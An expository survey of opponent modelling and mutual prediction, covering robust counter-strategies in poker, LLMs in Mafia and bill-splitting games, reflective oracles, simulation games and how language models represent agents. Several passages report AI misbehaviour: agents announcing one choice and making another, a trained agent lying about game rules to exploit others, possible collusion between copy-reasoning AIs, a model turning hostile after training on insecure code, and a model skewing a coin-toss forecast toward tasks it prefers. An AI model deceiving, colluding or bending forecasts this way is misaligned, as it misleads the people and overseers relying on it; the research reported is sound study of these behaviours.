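Holding in the flank game is a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of the flank game is 0. A strategy's exploitability is how far below the game's value the worst possible opponent could push the strategy's average payoff. It is 0 for holding, 1 for raiding and 6 for attacking.

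Always playing the equilibrium is safe, but it wins nothing from an opponent that really does keep leaving its flank open. Albrecht and Stone describe several methods that compromise, using a parameter between 0 and 1 to set whether the player trusts its model completely, ignores it and plays safe, or does something in between. In the simplest version, the player flips a weighted coin before each game to choose between the best response to the model and the equilibrium. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) treats this version as a baseline.

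Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a better compromise, which they call a restricted Nash response. In the flank game it works as follows:

1. The player writes down its model of the opponent, which here is "the flank is always open".
2. It imagines a modified game. With probability $p$ the opponent must follow the model, and with probability $1-p$ it may do whatever it likes. The player can't see which.
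3. It finds an equilibrium of the modified game and plays its own part of it.

When the opponent is free to choose, it guards the flank, since that is never worse for it. Holding is therefore worth 0 to the player, raiding $3p - 1$ and attacking $9p - 6$:

| $p$ | Hold | Raid | Attack | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −4.2 | Hold |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | Raid |
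| 0.9 | 0 | +1.7 | +2.1 | Attack |

Raiding wins two thirds as much as attacking if the model is right, and risks a sixth as much if it is wrong. To win the same 2 points a round by flipping a coin between holding and attacking, the player would have to attack two thirds of the time, and could lose 4 points a round on average instead of 1. (The free opponent's choice is obvious in this game. In poker it depends on the player's strategy, so a program has to solve for both together.)

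Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy offers a better compromise. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability $\varepsilon$, no other strategy that is at least as safe earns more against the modelled opponent. The player's expected payoff in the modified game is

$$p\,u(\sigma, \text{model}) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon)$$

where $\sigma$ is the player's strategy, $u$ its payoff against the model and $v$ the value of the original game. The second term is $v - \varepsilon$ because a free opponent does as much damage as it can. If another strategy were equally safe and earned more against the model, it would increase the first term without reducing the second. The player would then have a reason to switch, so the original strategy couldn't have been part of an equilibrium.

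### Results from poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They watched a poker program play, typically for 5 million hands, then built a model from the frequencies of its moves and calculated a response. They played each response against the program it was designed to beat and against seven others. They chose $p$ so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that always folds loses 750 on this scale.

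| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average against all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | +2170 | −142 | +582 | +78 |
| A80 | +1048 | −148 | +293 | +46 |
| PsOpti6 | +330 | −14 | +234 | +57 |
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 | +85 | +43 |

A near-equilibrium strategy averaged +56 against the same eight opponents but won only 93 from A60. The restricted responses did about as well on average and much better against the program they had modelled. Full best responses were fragile even when the model was nearly right. Two of the other programs were produced by the same method, run for different lengths of time. The best response to the first program won 106 from it, but the best response to the second won only 75 from the first. With restricted responses, the difference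 was 6.

The theorem takes the model as given, but two years later Johanson and Bowling showed how much the results depend on it. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, increasing $p$ made their strategies both easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent. Even a million games of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because it never entered many of the situations that a counter-strategy would lead it into, and the model used a default guess for those situations.

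They solved this by setting $p$ separately for each decision, according to how much evidence they had about it. The buyer would then trust the model of the supplier on small orders but set $p$ close to zero for a large one.

### Checking the strategy instead of the model

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a check to the method that doesn't depend on the model. Li and Huang tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Their program treats an opponent's habit as real only once the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then calculates restricted responses for several values of $p$. Before using one, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that exceeds a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can still reduce the program's winnings, but its expected loss stays within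 the limit.

One of the test opponents first played with an obvious weakness, then switched to the most damaging reply once the program began to exploit it. With the budget, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without it, the same program lost an average of 1.25, and more than 3 on some hands. Li and Huang also compared the restricted response with a coin flip between the best response and the equilibrium, using the same model and $p = 0.5$ for both. The worst-case loss was 2.04 chips per hand for the coin flip and about 0.15 for the restricted response.

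The drawback is that the program adapts slowly. When an opponent's errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program could need about a thousand relevant observations to confirm one error. After 800 hands it had departed from equilibrium play against only one of twelve such opponents, and after 5,000 hands against seven.

The check also needs a complete description of the game, which the buyer doesn't have. An honest deal would benefit both sides, so one side's gain isn't always the other's loss, and a buyer who assumed the worst would never place the order. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) extends safe responses to games of this kind, with one setting for confidence in the prediction and another for how much risk the player will accept. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) tries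 to remove the motive for exploitation. Its algorithm adapts to the other player, but if it detects signs of exploitation it switches to a policy that holds the other player to a fair share. This threat works only while the two keep dealing with each other, so it wouldn't deter a supplier that planned to disappear after one large order.

### Language models facing deceptive players

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tested how well ten language models recognise deception when their success depends on it, using a small version of the party game Mafia. A mafioso eliminates one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors discuss for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The remaining villager knows only that one of the other two is lying.

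Over 14,000 games, Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about what it would have got by guessing. Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicted the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, quite well:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d)$$

Here $m$ measures how well the mafioso deceives, $d$ how well the detective reveals the truth, and $v$ how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two. For combinations of models that were not used to fit it, the formula had 77% less error than always forecasting 50%. Irrelevant details also affected the votes. For example, detectives did 7 percentage points better when they spoke last.

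In another Mafia experiment, GPT-4-Turbo read game transcripts and tried to name the two mafia members. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) reports that the model correctly named at least one in 52% of the games between GPT-4o agents and 59% of the games between humans, and concludes that the AI players were better at deceiving. The evidence is thin, since there were only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, and random guessing would have succeeded in 38% and 40% of them, respectively. The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with 6 for the humans, so GPT-4-Turbo was reading very different material in the two cases.

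In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models observe each other's honesty over ten rounds. In one of their games, five agents order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill. An agent always does better by ordering the expensive dish, but if everyone does, each gets 2 points, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. In each round, the agents plan privately, announce an order publicly, and then choose in secret. Afterwards they see what everyone chose and rate how much they trust each other.

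A single Llama 4 Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap persisted through all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama, unlike the other two models, treats announcements as commitments.

The payoffs support this only in part. They imply that the other agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. But in groups of five Llama agents, the agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated even though the others had announced the expensive dish. A general inclination to cooperate could therefore explain much of Llama's behaviour without any trust in announcements. Separating the two explanations would require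 controlling what the other agents announce.

Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to predict each other. In the first round, about 90% of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, all of them announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although they behaved just as selfishly as before. Honesty in one game also did not carry over to others. In groups of its own kind, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the restaurant game but only 15% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made.

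Training can also produce agents that exploit a particular weakness in other agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which two agents divide ten coins, and the coins are worth more to whichever agent holds the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning began to lie about which hand beats which. In two example transcripts, GPT-5 nano and GPT OSS 120B accepted the false rule and the division that followed from it. GPT OSS 120B worked through the arithmetic of the coins but didn't consider that the other agent might be lying.

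## Agents that predict each other

An opportunist that imitates an honest supplier is also predicting what the buyer will conclude from its deliveries. Once the buyer realises this, each side's prediction depends on the other's. To predict agent B, agent A has to work out what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on without end.

Suppose a firm and its rival each hold a one-day sale every week, on Friday or Saturday, and choose the day without knowing the other's choice. The rival has lower prices, so it gains if both sales fall on the same day, while the firm gains if they don't. Game theorists call this kind of game matching pennies. Whichever day the firm chose, the rival would want to choose it too, and the firm would then want to switch.

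### Cutting the regress short

Level-k reasoning stops at a fixed depth. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. If the level-0 rule is to hold the sale on Friday, because that is payday, the levels work out as follows:

| Level | Rival (wants the same day) | Firm (wants a different day) |
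|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday | Friday |
| 1 | Friday | Saturday |
| 2 | Saturday | Saturday |
| 3 | Saturday | Friday |
| 4 | Friday | Friday |

These levels of reasoning describe people fairly well. In a guessing game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran in 1995, players named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players should say about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Many first guesses were near 33 or 22, although players who followed the reasoning to its end would all have said 0.

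A level-k player can go wrong because it is certain that the other player is at level k−1. For example, a level-1 rival expects the firm to choose Friday, but a level-2 firm chooses Saturday. Throughout the table, a player whose opponent reasons one level deeper gets every forecast wrong. Reasoning more deeply doesn't necessarily help, since a level-3 rival beats a level-2 firm but a level-4 rival loses to it.

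Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, replace the certainty with probabilities. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and so keeps a probability for each possible state. In the interactive version, agent $i$ keeps probabilities over combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent $j$:

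$$IS_{i,\ell} = S \times M_{j,\ell-1}$$

$S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{j,\ell-1}$ is the set of models of $j$. Each model can include $j$'s beliefs about $i$, but these are nested one level less deeply than $i$'s own beliefs. At depth 0, an agent treats other agents as part of the environment. When $i$ observes something, it updates the probability of each model. It also updates the beliefs inside each model, since $j$ has been making observations too.

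For example, the firm might be 99% sure that its rival counts the firm's past sales and picks whichever day has been more common (Friday in a tie), except for a slip in 10% of weeks. The firm assigns the other 1% to the possibility that the rival picks at random. The rival actually reasons one level deeper. It keeps the same count, works out that the firm will avoid the day a counter would choose, and picks the other day too. The firm's forecast fails every week. Each failure multiplies the odds of "counter" against "random" by 0.1/0.5, so after ten weeks the firm is 99.999% sure that its rival picks at random. The firm still keeps losing, because its small remaining belief in counting is enough to tip its choice, and the rival can calculate which way.

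The true type is again missing from the list, as it was with the overstretched supplier. The firm could add a type that models the firm's own modelling, but a rival that models one level deeper would beat it. Each added level also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve the decision problem of every model nested inside another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar flaw in recent methods for training agents to anticipate how others will learn, which often assume that the others don't anticipate anything in return.

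### Why exact mutual prediction fails

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why agents that predict each other can't follow the chain of predictions to its end, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the firm and the rival each leave the choice of day to a deterministic program, and each program has a copy of the other's code. The firm's program could run the rival's program to predict its choice. But the rival's program would start by running the firm's, so neither would ever finish.

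A better prediction method wouldn't help. Suppose the firm's program will pick Friday. If the rival's program can predict this, it will pick Friday too. If the firm's program can predict that, it will pick Saturday, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from Saturday leads to the same contradiction.

A single program is enough to cause the problem. It queries a predictor about whether it will output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite, so either prediction makes itself false. The same can happen when people read a forecast about themselves. A more powerful predictor does not remove the problem. For example, a "halting oracle", a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, would make ordinary programs predictable, but not programs that can also query the oracle.

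### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. (It is unrelated to the question-answering AIs discussed above.) The reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

A query consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, it must obey two rules:

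$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) \text{ is always } 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) \text{ is always } 0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Now let $M$ be the contrary program, which queries $O(M, \tfrac12)$ and outputs the opposite of the reply. Let $q$ be the probability that the reply is 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were greater than 1/2, the first rule would make the reply always 1, so $1-q$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $1-q$ were less than 1/2, the second rule would make the reply always 0, so $1-q$ would be 1, also a contradiction. So $q = 1/2$, which means the oracle replies by tossing a fair coin and $M$ outputs 1 half the time. The rules allow a random reply here because the probability that $M$ outputs 1 equals the threshold in the query. A contrary program that used a threshold of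 0.3 instead would output 1 with probability 0.3.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle obeys both rules for all such programs at once. An agent can use it to choose between two options without simulating anybody. It writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are its expected payoffs from the two options, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes option 1 if the reply is yes. In the sales example, let Friday be option 1 and let a win be worth 1. If the firm picks Friday with probability $f$, the rival expects $f$ from Friday and $1-f$ from Saturday, and the formula comes to $f$. So the rival is simply asking whether the firm is more likely than not to pick Friday. The firm asks the mirror image of this question about the rival. The only consistent set of replies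 has each of them picking Friday half the time.

That is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Agents that share a reflective oracle and choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, so an outside predictor that knew only the rules and payoffs couldn't tell which it would be.

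### Beliefs that include the other agent

The programs above know each other's code, whereas real agents usually have to learn how others behave. Kalai and Lehrer's condition for accurate forecasts, that the prior gives some probability to what really happens, is known as a "grain of truth". If every player of an endlessly repeated game meets this condition, their play also ends up close to a Nash equilibrium. But each player chooses a best response to its own beliefs about the others, and this may be a strategy to which the others gave no probability. The players therefore need a class of strategies that also contains the best response to any reasonable beliefs about that class.

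Such classes are easy to find only when they are tiny. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until the other player defects or a fixed round arrives, and defects from then on. The class also includes the strategy with no fixed round. If a player believes that the other follows one of these strategies, the best response is also in the class. This stops being true if the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move. A player that might be facing tit for tat may do better by cooperating again after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

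Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing best response to the class doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses. Starting with all computable strategies doesn't help either, since the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable.

Leike and colleagues found a large class that works, consisting of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to a reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They also gave an algorithm for approximating a suitable oracle, which starts by listing all possible queries. At step $k$, it considers tables of rough answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, and discards any table that already violates the rules. As $k$ grows, the remaining tables converge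 on a reflective oracle.

Mathematicians call such an object limit-computable. The approximations eventually become as accurate as desired, but there is no way to know when they have. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, because a contrary program could then run the same calculation and, without any randomness, do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

If players are also unsure of the rules of the game, a grain of truth may not be enough, because a player that believes an experiment could be disastrous will never try it and so never learn whether it is. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The chance that each player is within any given margin of a best response then tends to 1.

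Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original players, who simply do what seems best given their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies that proof. For instance, if the firm and its rival care almost entirely about the current week, both will eventually choose Friday about half the time, although neither set out to be unpredictable.

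This seems to conflict with a 2001 result by Foster and Young, who showed that adding a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies makes the players almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only when both options look exactly equally good, and random payoffs almost never allow such a tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary real-valued changes fall outside their setting. Their oracle also affects the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties.

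The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is harder to defend, as Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but two competing firms would have no obvious reason to share an oracle. The results show that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but they don't provide a method that a firm could run.

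### Agents that also predict themselves

In all these models, an agent has beliefs about the world around it and treats its own choice as something separate. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have beliefs about complete "universes", each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, and learn from both. If $w(\lambda)$ is the probability of universe $\lambda$, an agent that takes action $a$ updates it to

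$$w(\lambda \mid a) = \frac{w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

where $\lambda(a)$ is the probability of the action in that universe and $\rho(a)$ is its average over all universes. This is just Bayes' rule with the agent's own action as the evidence. It makes a difference when other agents may be similar, perhaps because a company built them from the same base model. What the agent does is then evidence of what they will do.

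Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy. Otherwise it assumes that the other's policy comes independently from the same pool as its own, and would cooperate this round with probability $c$. The agent's expected payoffs are

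$$\text{cooperate: } 2\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)c \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-\alpha)c$$

so it cooperates if $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues show that two identical agents can get there even if $\alpha$ starts much lower. Every round in which their moves match raises $\alpha$, even if both defected, because copies always make the same move and unrelated agents only sometimes do. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ starts at 20% and that, against an opponent that keeps defecting, 10% of the policies in the pool would defect forever and half of the others still defecting would stop each round.

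| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool that would have defected throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 55% | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 32.5% | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 21.25% | 54% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. If $\alpha$ had started below 1/11, or about 9%, they would have defected forever. A predictor that assumed Nash equilibrium play would have forecast defection in every round, which would have been correct only for the first three.

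Whether such cooperation is rational is an old dispute. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, and whatever the other does, defecting earns one point more. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever action would be the best news, and learning that one has cooperated is good news about a copy. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view, partly because it allows more cooperation. They also argue that it suits today's AI models, which estimate what tends to follow an action and can't easily work out the effect of an intervention. In Pearl's terms, these models are better at seeing than at doing. (Two question-answering AIs that took each other for copies could use the same reasoning to collude.)

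Analyzing agents of this kind requires a new notion of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent considering a different move assumes that the others' policies would stay the same. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its move reveals about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one account of how their policies are related, and use it to judge what would follow from a move that nobody makes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. If an agent's beliefs about itself carry no information about the others, the usual Nash results hold.

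The word "subjective" matters here because an agent that believes it is playing a copy will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates. The agent could earn 3 points a round by defecting, but it never defects, so it never learns this.

The amount of cooperation thus depends heavily on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for one that favours simple universes. Describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing two different agents of similar complexity, so this prior makes copies fairly likely from the start. They give two proofs that beliefs of this kind can contain a grain of truth, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new construction called a reflective universal inductor. Like the earlier results, these describe an ideal agent.

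### Paying to simulate another agent

The regress disappears if only one of the agents can look at the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other in advance and see what it will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct it to take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and walks away, and neither side earns anything. Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it, at a cost of $7,000. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

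| Alice's choice | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates Bobble five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and an average of 150/6 = 25 by defecting. Alice gets 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 by trusting and 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 by simulating. If Bobble never defected, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would then gain by defecting.

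If simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, she would never simulate. At any positive cost, there are also equilibria in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so the option to simulate makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result about games in which a lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the second player could openly commit to its best move. Under a mild technical condition, if simulation takes few enough resources, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the original ones.

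In other games, one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the Friday and Saturday sales, and only the simulator can benefit. In still others, simulation can hurt the simulator even when it uses no resources. In one example, the second player normally picks an option that gives the simulator 2 points and itself 1. If it knows that the simulator will simulate it first, it can switch to an option that would otherwise have earned both of them nothing. The simulator sees this and adapts, so it gets 1 point and the second player gets 2.

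Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and the second would then protect their joint savings with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first person has no reason to try to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail. If the first person can easily simulate the second choosing a password, stealing becomes safe and pays 200. The second person foresees this and refuses to start the business. Promising not to simulate wouldn't help, since the first person would gain by breaking the promise.

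All this assumes that the simulation is perfect, down to the outcome of any random choice the other agent makes. The other agent must also be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. Bobble could also show Alice the wrong code, or change the code afterwards.

If both sides can simulate each other, the infinite loop returns, but a little randomness can break it. In 2019, Oesterheld described a program that does this in the prisoner's dilemma. With some small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, which takes about a hundred simulations on average. Every program in the chain then copies that move,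 so both players cooperate.

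## How language models and world models represent agents

Alice could simulate Bobble's AI because Bobble gave her some of its code, but a language model has to predict people without anything like their code. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which people wrote for reasons of their own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a way to think about what such a model learns, and therefore what its forecasts mean.

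### Text as the output of a camera

An AI might predict what a security camera in a vault will show. If it predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond may still be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict well, the AI needs to represent both the vault and the camera internally, but its output describes only the picture.

On the predictor reading, a language model is in the same position. Its "camera" is the process that turned events into training data: somebody did something, somebody else wrote about it, a website published the result, and a program collected and filtered the page. The model's hidden states are internal variables that represent the people and events behind the text. The model infers which states probably produced the text so far, then uses them to predict the next token.

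A prompt is then an observation conditional, a request to predict what follows if a certain observation is made, rather than if a certain fact is true. Suppose the firm from the pricing case asks a language model to complete the sentence "In March the firm raised its price to €12, and by June its rival had". Suppose also that 80% of such price rises in the model's training text follow an increase in material costs, after which rivals raise their prices too. In the other 20%, a firm raises its price alone and its rival cuts. The model will put the chance of a cut at 20%, which is a good forecast of how the sentence continues. But the firm knows that its own costs haven't changed, so it should base its decision on a chance close to 100%. Pearl calls this the difference between seeing, as in the prompt, and doing, as in the firm's decision.

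More text can bring the two closer together. Suppose the firm adds a sentence reporting that material costs were flat, and that such a sentence appears in 90% of articles about a firm acting alone and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. The chance of a cut rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%$$

The missing 18% is the chance that the article is wrong about costs. The firm can reduce that chance by adding more reports, but it can't simply tell the model that costs were flat.

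*Conditioning Predictive Models* shows how much the apparent source of a text can affect what a model writes. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution, much as a real article would. With "ARC Technical Report" added before the title (ARC is an AI safety research group), it wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The added words made such a claim more likely, but nobody could tell from the text whether the solution was the best the model could produce.

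Forecasts have a further problem, which is that a model may treat a document dated 2050 as something a present-day author made up. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022. It was hardly a careful judge, since it accepted an article about success in the US midterm elections even in years without any. Developers could train on text in date order, or attach a date and web address to every document so that users can ask for a future one. (Asking for an improbably good document is risky in another way, because its likeliest author may be a hostile AI.)

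### Modelling the author's surroundings

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a language model needs to model an author's circumstances as well as the author, because both affect what the author writes. The rival's next press release depends on its stock, its customers and the firm's price, so a model that predicts press releases well must take account of all three. Modelling distant events in more detail improves its predictions less and less, so it probably represents the author's immediate surroundings in the most detail.

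*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after pretraining but before any further training. In a story the model helped complete, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to track what each character wants and knows, and what the story's author is trying to do.

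The argument is convincing about which information a good prediction depends on, but less so about how a network uses that information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* offers the backwards inference only as a conceptual picture, and it also lists rival views. A language model might be a loose collection of heuristics, such as "secret rivals in stories betray each other". It might instead be a simulator that picks a character from a repertoire and continues as that character would, or an agent with a goal of its own, such as accurate prediction over the long run. Such an agent could give a worse answer now to make later text easier to predict, whereas a pure predictor chooses each output only for that output's accuracy.

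One test for heuristics is to alter a familiar story so that the usual ending no longer makes sense. For example, if David accepted a different job that morning, he has no reason to write Linda a bad reference. A model that still has him write one may be completing a familiar plot instead of keeping track of his goals. Psychologists' tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) can be altered in the same way, which matters because the standard stories are widely available online.

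Marks and colleagues mention that AI assistants give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. They attribute this to the model's limited ability rather than to the absence of a simulated character. Similarly, a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. This explanation may be true, but it makes their view harder to test, since limited ability could explain almost any odd behaviour.

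### What later training changes

A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model. Developers then usually put it through post-training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers, among other things. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines how the model represents one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

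This would explain a surprising result they cite. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, it began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. In terms of types, unrequested insecure code is evidence that its author is malicious, while the same code written on request shows only that the author follows instructions.

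Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after this kind of training. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how badly the model behaved, so the pattern helped cause the behaviour. But it represents a character trait, which is much less specific than what a particular person believes at a particular moment.

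Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, which can serve an aim that no character has, such as by switching characters whenever a user seems bored. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and plays characters to achieve them.

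One experiment is directly relevant to forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one task for heads and another for tails. The message breaks off at "it came up". In one version, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions, built from five tasks the model tends to choose and five it tends to avoid, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model typically stayed close to 50%.

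The model was completing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected the model's forecast of an event the Assistant didn't control. A system that did this with elections would forecast them poorly however much it knew. But in the poison example, a general tendency to avoid harmful text would also favour "heads", even without a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which view is right.

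### Predicting choices in experiments

Researchers can measure how well these models predict people without knowing how they work internally. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. The resulting model, Centaur, adds 0.15% to Llama's parameters.

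For participants whose data it wasn't trained on, Centaur gave the choices they made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log scores that Binz and colleagues report.) Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. When it generated its own choices in a learning task, it also reproduced the mixture of strategies found among people, not just their average behaviour.

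Ordinary post-training, by contrast, makes models worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. Among the Qwen models, the difference for instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

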